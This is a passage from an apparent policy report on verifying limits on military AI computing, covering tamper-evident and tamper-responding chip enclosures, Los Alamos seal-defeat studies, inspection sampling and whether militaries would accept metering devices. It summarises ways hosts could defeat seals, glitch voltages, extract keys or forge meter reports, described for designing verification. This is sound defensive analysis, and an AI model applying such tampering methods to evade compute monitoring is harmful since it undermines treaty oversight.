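Nobody has shown that a housing can keep a state out indefinitely. According to a talk description from the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference, an adversary with enough time to image or modify a chip can copy its design and extract its secrets, even while the chip is running. Petrie and Aarne also think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. The realistic options are therefore housings that respond to tampering, show evidence of it, or do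 both.

### The secure enclosure

In the flexHEG design, the secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne describe how it could detect an attack and respond:

1. A thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls. A circuit keeps measuring its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills or cuts through.
2. Other sensors look for radiation, laser light, sudden voltage changes and unusual temperatures. Attackers use brief voltage changes, for example, to make a processor accept software with a false signature.
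3. If a reading is out of range, the response circuit erases the secret keys, and the device can no longer sign reports.
4. If the parties have chosen this option, the circuit also destroys the AI chip.

A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. Several sensors should be able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one part.

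The circuit could destroy the chip by discharging large capacitors into it, and engineers could add these capacitors to existing hardware. It could also set thousands of *antifuses*, tiny links that a high voltage permanently closes, but the manufacturer would have to design these into the chip. A more experimental option is to burn the chip with a reactive powder called nanothermite. In Petrie and colleagues' overview, the detection and response circuits are self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely, which matters to a military that fears a rival could disable its chips.

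A *physically unclonable function* could replace the battery. The device would measure tiny manufacturing differences in the conductor and calculate its key from them each time it needed to sign. Cutting the conductor would change the measurements and destroy the key. But calculating the key can take seconds, while the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds. The key also passes through wires and registers when the device uses it, where an attacker with a fine probe or a laser might read it.

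AI chips are harder to enclose than small cryptographic devices because they give off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. Air cooling needs openings in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but blocks a straight tool, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass heat to another loop outside.

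The number of chips in a sealed box is limited because chips fail and nobody should open the box to repair them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. If, for example, 3% of chips failed each year, a box of eight would have a 78% chance of getting through the year without a failure, and a rack of 72 would have an 11% chance. Designers could include spare chips, but a larger box also has more surface to defend, and a single break-in would give an attacker more chips.

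Small boxes avoid these problems, but everything that passes between them must be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power. They estimate that encrypting its memory traffic as well would take another 11% if the memory were outside the enclosure. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The encryption protects data on the cables but does not show whether anyone has opened the rack.

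Enclosing only a small meter would avoid most of these problems, but the host could then tamper with the wires between the meter and the chip. Enclosing both would protect those wires too.

### Seals and sealed modules under attack

Much of the public evidence on tamper detection comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, where a team spent years defeating security seals. A seal is meant to show that someone has opened a container, not to prevent them from opening it. An attacker defeats a seal by opening it and then closing or replacing it so that inspectors notice nothing in their usual inspection.

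Johnston, Garcia and Grace (1995), in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, reported that they could defeat all 79 seals they examined. Some of these were in use, or under consideration, for nuclear security and arms control. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, extended the work to 94 seals and again defeated every one:

| 132 demonstrated attacks on 94 seals | Average | Lowest | Highest |
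|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one practised person | 4.3 minutes | 3 seconds | 125 minutes |
| Cost of tools and materials | $56 | $0.15 | $750 |

Expensive seals were hardly better. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added about one second to the time needed to defeat it.

By 2002 the team had defeated all 198 seal designs it tested, using 289 different attacks. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones. Simple changes to a seal, or to how people used it, could often improve it dramatically, but users almost never made them.

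The team also graded each attack by how thorough an inspection it could survive. Johnston and Garcia's *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* describes four levels of inspection: the normal one, a very careful look at the outside, a careful look inside as well, and the best forensic methods available. The team knew of no method that would reveal about 15% of the 289 attacks, or some 43, and so graded them at the highest level.

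These results are a poor guide to a modern enclosure. They are more than twenty years old, and 91 of the 94 seals in the earlier study used no electricity, so they had no sensors and no keys to erase. But the attackers used only cheap, widely available tools, while a host state would have a national laboratory.

Sealed cryptographic modules, which banks use to protect keys, are a closer match. FIPS 140, the US government standard for them, has four levels. The IBM 4758 came on the market in 1998 with a tamper-responding enclosure rated at the highest level, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. Researchers at Cambridge later extracted a key from one by exploiting a weakness in its banking software, without opening the case.

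In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. That is a better record than the seals have, but it doesn't show whether the devices could withstand a state, because a state that broke one would be unlikely to announce it.

The makers of these modules also reveal little about how the modules detect tampering, because attackers could use the information. Rival states would want to inspect every detail of an enclosure before trusting it, so its design would lose some of the secrecy that protects existing modules.

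### Should the device respond, or only show traces?

Petrie and Aarne choose between tamper response and tamper evidence by asking whether the owner needs to hide the cheating. A covert cheat wants to stay in the agreement, so it will avoid tampering that others could detect. An overt cheat breaks the agreement openly and doesn't care about leaving traces. Verification deals with covert cheats, because a state that has openly left an agreement has no use for forged reports. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient if tampering with a large number of devices would be noticed. Enforcement is more demanding, because a device meant to block forbidden work has to disable the chip before its owner can disable the block.

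Ansari also argues for evidence of tampering, but starts from what different attackers can do. Companies avoiding regulation would mostly look for software flaws. Well-funded groups might disturb the voltage of selected chips or work out keys from their power use. A state could remove a chip's packaging, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with an ion beam. But its engineers would have to work on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible. The device should therefore make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and groups, and ensure that a state's attack leaves traces. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check declared nuclear material.

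Nuclear verification has a good record, but that record is little evidence of whether seals would survive a serious attack by a host state. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of treaty: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and those banning tests. Earlier, weaker systems had missed secret nuclear facilities. Baker also found no sign that any state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, so the seals there may never have faced a serious attack.

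Ansari's argument about scale also has an exception at an excluded site. The host could forge the total by attacking only the collecting device, and it could plausibly have a laboratory work on that one device for months.

### Evidence that nobody may look at

IAEA inspectors go into the facilities and look at the seals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates checking good tamper-evident chips for tampering during an inspection as easy. Inspectors can't enter an excluded site, so a seal there could stay broken for years without the verifying state finding out.

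Erasing the key partly solves this problem, because a device without its key cannot sign the next report. The verifying state would notice the missing signature without sending inspectors to the site. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) proposed a similar principle, anti-evidence, in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*. A conventional seal has to preserve the traces of an attack until someone inspects it, which gives the attacker time to remove them. An anti-evidence seal starts with secret information showing that nobody has opened it, and erases that information when someone does.

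An excluded site therefore needs key erasure even if the parties want only verification. It does not need a circuit that destroys the chip.

A missing signature is still ambiguous, because devices also fail by accident. Petrie and Aarne propose having each chip send frequent "all OK" signals and investigating any chip that stops. But the host could ruin devices while practicing an attack and report them as ordinary failures. It could also set off false alarms on purpose. Johnston and Garcia give the example of burglars who shake a bank's windows for several nights, until the police respond slowly or not at all. A host could keep triggering the sensors with vibration or heat until the verifying state agreed to make them less sensitive.

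Erasure also does nothing if the attack gets past the sensors, because the device keeps signing reports. The verifying state then needs a way to examine devices from a building it cannot enter. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host carries out devices that the verifying state names | A laboratory can take them apart | The host may hand over clean copies |
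| Random exchange: new devices regularly replace randomly chosen old ones | The host has less time with each device | New devices may bring in new backdoors |
| Inspection in a room at the fence, after which the device goes back | Host staff can watch, and no device leaves for good | Inspectors may miss damage that only a laboratory can find |
| Reference stock: both states lock away devices from the same batch | Examiners know what an untouched device looks like | The stock alone gives no information about the site |

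A host could destroy a device to get its key, load the key into an untouched spare, and hand over the spare for inspection. To prevent this, each device needs a physical mark that is very hard to reproduce or move, such as a random pattern in the material of its case, and both states should photograph the mark before installation. A serial number would not be enough, because the host could copy it. The host should also have to deliver devices soon after learning which ones to bring, so that its engineers have little time to repair any damage.

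**Secrets in the device.** A device that contains an AI chip may still hold parts of a model or other secret data. The host would want to erase the device's memory before releasing it to inspectors, which could also erase signs of altered software. A separate meter that had never received such data would be much easier to release.

Suppose a site has 2,000 devices and exchanges a tenth of them every quarter, or 800 a year. If each contained an H100 at the 2025 price of about $31,000, the replacements would cost about $25 million a year. Replacing separate meters would cost far less. Inspecting devices at the fence would cost even less, because most of them would go back into service.

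The methods work best together. When a batch arrives, the two states could draw lots to decide which devices go to the site, which go to their laboratories and which go into a store with two locks. The stored devices would serve as replacements for random exchange. Inspectors could examine most devices at the fence and send a few to a laboratory to look for damage that portable instruments miss.

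### How many devices to examine

Inspectors do not need to examine every device. Baker and colleagues propose routine checks on a random sample of tamper-evident enclosures. If a site has *N* devices, *K* of them altered, and inspectors examine *n*, the chance of finding at least one altered device is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. When *K* is small compared with *N*, this is close to 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*. If an examination recognises an altered device only with probability *d*, the chance is about 1 − (1 − *dn*/*N*)^*K*.

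For an illustrative site with 2,000 devices, the results are as follows:

| Devices examined | 20 altered, all recognisable | 20 altered, each recognised half the time | 1 altered, always recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 40% | 5% |
| 300 | 96% | 79% | 15% |
| 600 | 99.9% | 96% | 30% |

If inspectors failed to recognise half of the altered devices they examined, they would need 600 examinations instead of 300 for a 96% chance of detection. If they could never recognise the attack, as with the 43 or so at Los Alamos, they would find nothing even if they examined all 2,000 devices.

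Examining a small number of devices would probably expose a large fraud. To hide 10^25 operations in a quarter, the site in the sample report would have to falsify the readings of about 1,300 of its 10,000 chips. With one device per chip, examining 22 devices would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been altered. If examiners recognised only half of the altered devices, they would need to examine 45 for the same chance.

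If 20 of the 2,000 devices stayed altered and inspectors drew a new sample of 100 each quarter, the chance of finding at least one would rise from 64% after the first quarter to 98% after a year. The host could reduce the risk of being caught by altering devices only for the quarter in which it needed them, but it would have to alter them again each time.

Sampling is a poor way to protect the collecting device, because there is only one. Examining 300 of 2,000 devices would miss it 85% of the time. The parties should replace it every quarter and send the old one to a laboratory. The host would have only 90 days to attack each collecting device, and examiners would check every one. The parties could also use two collecting devices from different makers and accept a total only if both signed the same figure.

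False alarms limit how suspicious examiners can be. Johnston and Garcia explain that missing fewer real attacks usually means accusing more innocent users. If examiners wrongly flagged 1% of untouched devices, a sample of 300 would produce about three false accusations, and an honest host would have only a 5% chance of facing none. A suspicious result should therefore lead to a second examination, ideally by experts from both states, before anyone alleges a violation.

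Baker's plan for checking AI chips combines random samples with video surveillance and tips from people who know about the tampering. Outsiders could not watch cameras at an excluded site, but informants might still come forward, and Petrie and Aarne think a state's covert operation could involve hundreds of people.

### Prototypes and timetables

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated either the flexHEG design or Petrie's embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack.

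Ansari cites 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them, or five and a half to eight years in total. If chip companies started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The estimate is for on-chip mechanisms in general, not specifically for one that could resist a state.

A tamper-evident enclosure could be ready sooner because it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimate that engineers could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres in two to ten person-years, and that operators could use the result within one to three years. Outside experts would try to break the design before anyone relied on it. An open guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40 person-years to design. If the parties could fit the equipment to the chips already at a single excluded site, they would not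 have to wait for new chips to spread through the industry.

The public prototypes cover only parts of the problem:

- **Power measurement.** In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power readings. It does not solve the problem of physical protection.
- **Radio sensing.** Researchers have built an enclosure that detects intrusion by changes in radio signals inside it. The detection tests that Petrie and Aarne knew of had used only metal probes, so they do not show whether it would notice plastic or glass tools.
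- **Network gateway.** Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device that would record hashes of all data entering and leaving a cluster and remove covert signals from the traffic. They still have to build a demonstration device, which they expect to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

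Like Cankaya's system for existing data centres, the gateway would not need a processor that both states trust. This would make an unbreakable enclosure less important, but the gateway would not count operations.

### A compromised factory

An enclosure cannot make up for a flaw that existed before it was sealed. Ansari considers such flaws a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one change at the factory can affect a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that helps design the hardware could make the enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser, or place circuits so that they interfere with each other under conditions only its engineers know.

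To find such a flaw, examiners have to compare devices from the site with the published design. Comparing them with the reference stock would not reveal it, since every device would have it. Petrie and Aarne propose scanning randomly chosen chips for differences. Scanning would not find a weakness in the design, and it could miss the changes to a chip's chemistry that Cankaya considers nearly impossible to detect.

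The guarantee processor could also run on reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, whose regular structure may be easier to inspect. Engineers can arrange the same logic on them in many different ways, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which part to alter. Another option is to put three processors from different manufacturers in each device and accept the majority result. One compromised processor could not then falsify a reading, but two manufacturers working together could.

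Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying state could rely on a supply chain it trusts, with both sides vetting the devices. The host would want to check just as carefully for backdoors. It could test and dismantle devices from the reference stock, but its engineers would learn from each one how to open the next. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of spares and dismantle devices together.

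Even a perfect enclosure would protect only the readings from the chips inside it, so the total would still omit any chips that the manufacturer never registered.

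## Would a military let the device in?

Even if nobody could tamper with the device, the host state's security officers would have to approve a rival's request to install it. Their job is to keep foreign electronics away from secret work.

### Why proof of compliance can expose weakness

Arms races cost so much that rivals should often prefer an agreement that leaves them equally strong for less money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such agreements are rare because monitoring must meet two requirements at once. It must catch cheating often enough to deter it (the *transparency requirement*), but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more from attacking or arming than from keeping the agreement (the *security requirement*). If no level of access meets both, the two sides go on arming.

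In their model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the transparency requirement is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) · *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. A success always becomes known, and monitors catch an unfinished attempt with probability τ. *S* is the extra value the agreement creates, which a cheat risks losing.

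For example, suppose *G* = 50, *k* = 1 and *S* = 10. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitors have to catch at least a third of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 20% and nothing else changes, they have to catch at least 88%.

A small chip allowance can make up for weak monitoring because it slows a forbidden run, which gives monitors much longer to notice. At peak speed, a forbidden run of 10^25 operations would take 12 days on 10,000 chips and 193 days on 600.

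Whether a state can meet the security requirement depends on which other secrets are kept at the same sites as the weapons, which Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets. They use this idea to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Easy access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later war. Negotiators who exclude military AI sites from inspection would make the same choice.

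Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors show how badly a refusal can be misread. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspectors at such sites although it no longer had the weapons, and senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt. A military that refused a metering device might likewise be protecting only its ordinary secrets.

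### Do totals escape the problem?

Reporting only total computing protects most secrets about what else is at the site. The closest successful precedent in Coe and Vaynman's history is the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The later proposal limited intrusive inspection to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. Both governments came to see the risk to their secrets as small and signed the treaty.

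But the total itself can be a secret. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". The First Lord of the Admiralty called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard", and Britain could live with it only while other countries did not know about it. Ministers also worried that if France learned how little Britain had, France would have reason to doubt the British promise to defend it against Germany.

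An army with 400 AI chips might have the same worry if its rivals believed it had 10,000. For such a state, an exact total could be more dangerous than a visit to one well-stocked base. Releasing only a proof that the chip count and the operations are both below their caps would hide how few chips the state has. The caps would have to be the same for every state, or at least not be based on each state's actual holdings.

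Reporting only totals does less to meet the transparency requirement. The missile sensor only had to distinguish two kinds of missile as they left a factory, while an operation counter has to work for years in a building that the people reading it cannot enter. If the host can forge the counter's reports, transparency (τ) is low, even if the reports reveal few secrets. By Coe and Vaynman's argument, totals are therefore better than inspections for security but worse for detection.

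### Could it spy on the work?

An attached device might copy model weights, record what the chips were doing or pick up conversations in the room. The host could prevent much of this by limiting what the device can sense. Baker and colleagues say the main advantage of monitoring features built into AI chips is maximum transparency into the chips' work, but at a site closed to inspectors, that transparency is a reason to avoid such features.

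An electricity meter on the supply cable never receives the data the computers process. Frequent readings could still reveal the type of work, so engineers could choose a sensor that responds slowly and averages over an hour. The device would then never capture short-term changes in power use, and the host would not have to trust software to delete them.

A small memory also limits how much data a thief could take out in the meter. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes when stored at two bytes per parameter, so a meter with one megabyte of memory could hold only 1/200,000 of it. But one megabyte could hold more than 30,000 256-bit encryption keys, so the host would still need to keep the meter away from any circuit that handles keys.

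The collecting device is harder to clear because it has to communicate with every chip, and frequent replacement would regularly send a used one to a foreign laboratory. Host staff could read the device's whole memory before it left if the designers kept that memory small and included no hidden storage. Staff could check for hidden storage by taking apart devices from the same batch.

### Could it contain an off-switch?

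China raised this fear about American chips on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip it sold there. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting material. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Associated Press report, says the concern was that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. American lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act, with its location checks, two months earlier.

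In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control, and it rejected proposals to add such controls. It argued that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Its example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the backdoor undermined users' confidence.

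In the post, Nvidia supports diagnostics and performance monitoring "with the user's knowledge and consent", and a meter that both governments had agreed to could meet that condition. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers, but it is right to distinguish tools that measure what a chip does from tools that disable it.

The Chinese government was not reassured. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. Beijing may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so security fears may not fully explain the notices. Because the dispute involved imported chips and a civilian regulator, it doesn't show how a defence ministry would respond to a request to meter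 its own chips with a device it had helped design.

Developments in 2026 probably made Chinese officials more suspicious. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool that let customers monitor their chips across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Less than a year later, Nvidia was requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to deploy it, EconoTimes reported. A military could reasonably fear that a measuring device would be given new functions in the same way.

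Some proposals for verification hardware also include the power to disable chips. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each bloc of states a veto over the others' AI by letting it disable much of their computing through operating licences, so that lagging states could use the threat to make the leaders slow down or share technology. Baker and colleagues urge caution with monitors that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A military that feared a surprise attack would probably want no such function in the device.

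A device at an excluded site does not need a kill switch. Aarne and Petrie describe a verification-only configuration, in which owners can use their chips without restriction and other states rely on the threat of sanctions or retaliation. The host could confirm much of this physically. For example, a current clamp is a ring that closes around a cable and measures the current from its magnetic field. It does not interrupt the circuit, so host engineers could remove it and watch the servers keep running. They couldn't rule out a kill switch inside the AI chips, but a state that buys foreign chips runs that risk with or without the device.

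### Could it help an enemy aim?

The location field reveals little if the verifying state already knows the address. Timing checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to guide a weapon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly says that one advantage of attestation by the chips is that it might reveal only their general location. If the site's address is secret, the host could delay its replies to hide the exact distance, or the parties could leave out the location field.

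Letting foreign engineers in to install the meters may reveal more than the device itself would. They would see the power feeds, cooling plant and backup generators, which are the parts an attacker would most want to destroy. Host staff could install the meters instead, after practising with the foreign engineers on a mock-up elsewhere. The device could also contain a hidden radio beacon, so the host would want to shield it or keep it in a room that blocks radio signals.

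### Could a fault stop operations?

A commander would not want air defence or intelligence analysis to depend on a treaty device. If a clamp fails, the chips keep running, but the verifying state might assume that they ran at peak speed while readings were missing and count that computing against the allowance. In the earlier example of a state with 600 chips and an allowance of 5 × 10^24 operations over nine quarterly reports, one missing week would then use up 3.6 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the allowance. A second meter on the same cable would make such gaps rare.

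The agreement could also let a commander disconnect the meters for a limited time in an emergency. If the host disconnected them for fourteen days and the verifying state assumed computing at peak speed throughout, that would use 15% of the allowance. But the other side would notice a missing report, probably in the middle of a crisis, and might see it as preparation for war. Long reporting periods would help, because the host could disconnect and reconnect the meters before the next report was due.

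### Would the rules for secure rooms allow it?

Armed forces control which equipment may enter rooms where people handle secrets. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 705 governs rooms for the most sensitive intelligence, and an official has to accredit each room before it is used. A sealed foreign device would be difficult for that official to assess, because they would normally want to know what is inside the equipment and who made it.

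The simplest option is to keep the device out of the computer room. An electricity meter could sit where the supply cable enters the building, in a space with no secret data. It would also measure the power used by lights and cooling, which makes the limit on operations looser. If the parties wanted a counter inside the room, the host could build it in its own factory from a published design, and its officials could examine it as they would any domestic product. The verifying state would then have to check whether the host had followed the design.

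### Earning trust from both sides

Each side needs to examine the device without relying on the other's word. Aarne and Petrie would start from open designs, and they mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source projects for security hardware. They think experts can check existing software and chip logic fairly well. The science of physical defences is less established, so the sides may need to design the enclosure together.

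States that can't work together could try what Aarne and Petrie call an adversarial design, in which each bloc makes the enclosures for the chips that the other uses. Each would have a strong incentive to build an enclosure that the other could not open. The maker could hide a backdoor in the enclosure, but could exploit it only if it could reach the device. At an excluded site, the ban on visitors and the lack of an outside connection already make that difficult.

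Aarne and Petrie would not use this approach for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing system might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. A measuring device has no licensing system, so this objection doesn't apply, but the device could still have a flaw that leaks information. Alternatively, each side could supply one of two processors, and one bloc's enclosure could be placed inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie guess that such duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

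Aarne and Petrie want cameras and resident observers from each major bloc in every factory that makes the devices. Some machines could be built to produce only the device's design unless an international official approved another. A separate organisation would test each processor at a randomly chosen site. The observers would publish their procedures, and intelligence agencies would earn rewards for defeating those procedures in authorised trials.

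**Destructive examination.** Either side should be able to take finished devices apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one in a thousand, which gives a 63% chance of including at least one altered device if a thousand have been altered. Military orders would be much smaller. In the earlier example of 2,000 devices with 20 altered, the same rate would give only a 2% chance. Examining one in ten would raise it to 88%, and one in four to 99.7%. A state could afford to destroy a quarter of its cheap electricity meters but hardly a quarter of its AI chips, which is another reason to keep the meters separate from the chips.

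Neither government should be able to control which device is examined. Suppose the devices are numbered 0 to 1,999. Each government secretly picks a number in that range and sends the other a commitment to it. Both then open their commitments, add the numbers and subtract 2,000 if the sum is 2,000 or more. If one picked 1,731 and the other 412, they would examine device 143. A government that picks its number at random can be sure the result is random, whatever the other does.

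The two sides could start joint testing before they agreed on a treaty. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the nuclear test ban. Testing for AI would need much shorter cycles, and could perhaps begin with unofficial exercises or parallel tests in each country. The two militaries could install the meter intended for excluded sites in an ordinary data centre and let each side try to forge the meter's reports and smuggle information out.

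### Safeguards that work against each other

Most measures that reassure the host also give it more control over the report. The table lists some of the conflicts and a partial answer to each.

| What the host wants | How a dishonest host could use it | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|
| To read every message before release | Hold back an awkward report | Count the period of a late report at peak speed |
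| Its own staff to install the meters | Leave a second supply cable without a meter | Compare the readings with the heat visible from outside |
| A slow sensor | Feed it a false signal, which is easier to imitate than a detailed one | Fit two sensors of different types |
| A room that blocks radio signals | Move the device to another building unnoticed | Have the chips keep checking for their neighbours |
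| A right to disconnect in an emergency | Do forbidden work during the gap | Limit the number of days and count them at peak speed |

Signatures settle the conflict over messages fairly well, as in the 1978 missile scheme, because the host can withhold a report but not alter it. But a signature cannot prove that a meter is on the right cable, so signed reports become weaker evidence the more the host insists on installing the meters alone.

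Daley describes how fear of spying can create a loop. The fear leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Politicians at home then use that doubt to demand stricter monitoring, which makes the fear worse. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

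Negotiations over an excluded site could stall in the same way over how many devices to examine each year. Formulas can give the probability that examining a given number would detect a violation, but they can't determine what chance of missing one a government should accept.

### Moving AI off the base

States could avoid much of this by keeping large AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, an option that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists. The armed forces would still own and use the computing, but fewer secrets would be colocated with the chips, in Coe and Vaynman's terms. The table compares this option with metering a base.

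| | Meter on the base | Separate AI centre |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can check | Totals | Chips, cables and seals, and possibly the work |
| Secrets near the chips | Everything else on the base | Mainly the models and data |
| Main way to cheat | Forge the reports | Keep undeclared chips on the base |
| Weakness in wartime | The meter may reveal a surge | An enemy knows the address and can cut the cables |
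| Time needed | Years of development | Inspections can start once the centre is ready |

*Mechanisms* finds that physical access for inspectors can often replace technology that does not exist yet, and a separate centre makes that access possible. Large training runs don't need to take place beside a command post, so a separate centre is the better choice for them.

It is a poor fit for computing that must keep working when an enemy cuts communications. A commander might need a finished model on the base to analyse radar or drone images. The parties could allow a small number of metered chips there. Even a grossly falsified report would hide much less computing at 600 chips than at 10,000.

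Limiting the connections between chips might also help. *Mechanisms* describes groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from a finished model but not the much larger flow of data that groups need to train a model together. At peak speed, one group could perform about 10^24 operations in 90 days, so it would take over two years to reach 10^25 alone. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but someone would have to check that nobody added a faster cable, and on a closed base only the host could do that.

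Separation also has to be affordable. A military that has just built a data centre inside a base will not want to build another one outside it. Negotiators would have more success with sites that are still being planned.

### When would a military prefer to be metered?

A military might accept a meter if that were the only way to get one into its rival's data centres. If its analysts believe the rival's closed sites hold between 2,000 and 50,000 chips, cautious planners would prepare for 50,000. A report of 8,000, backed by factory records and checks at the gate, would let them prepare for far fewer, and the military might value the savings more than keeping its own total secret.

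The bargain is better for a state that has already lost much of that secrecy. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States believed during the Cold War that its open society put it at a disadvantage, because the Soviet Union could learn a good deal about it without any agreement. The United States therefore tended to favour cooperative monitoring, and the Soviet Union tended to resist it. A democracy whose budgets and company accounts show roughly how many AI chips its armed forces buy would give up little by reporting a count, while a more secretive rival would give up more and might want something else in return.

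States that benefit when others overestimate their strength would refuse, as Britain did. A state that is far ahead might also refuse. Daley argues that a state expecting to fall behind may welcome mutual monitoring, while a leader that expects a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to warn others of its progress. Monitoring is most attractive when neither side is sure that a lead would last.

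The reports exchanged also have to be equally reliable. If one state reports accurately and the other forges its reports, the first reveals its true total and receives a false one. Each side would therefore want the same device, the same reporting dates and the same right to examine samples. They could first exchange cryptographic commitments to their reports and reveal the figures only after both commitments had arrived, so that neither could change its figure after reading the other's.

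A metering arrangement can survive without an off-switch if each side can respond in kind. Aarne and Petrie argue that a state could stop taking part in military drone verification at any moment, but the arrangement could still hold if both sides want it and can respond when the other withdraws. Governments could begin informally, with one site each and no treaty, and stop if the reports proved useless. The first exchange should involve sites that neither side would mind revealing, because a failure there would do little harm.

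Timing could decide whether a leading state agrees. Aarne and Petrie expect that lagging states may want to negotiate early, while they still have military and economic leverage. A leader with a narrow lead might agree then to avoid a confrontation or an expensive race against an opponent it cannot see. Once the gap had grown, the lagging state would have much less to offer in exchange for information about the leader's closed sites.
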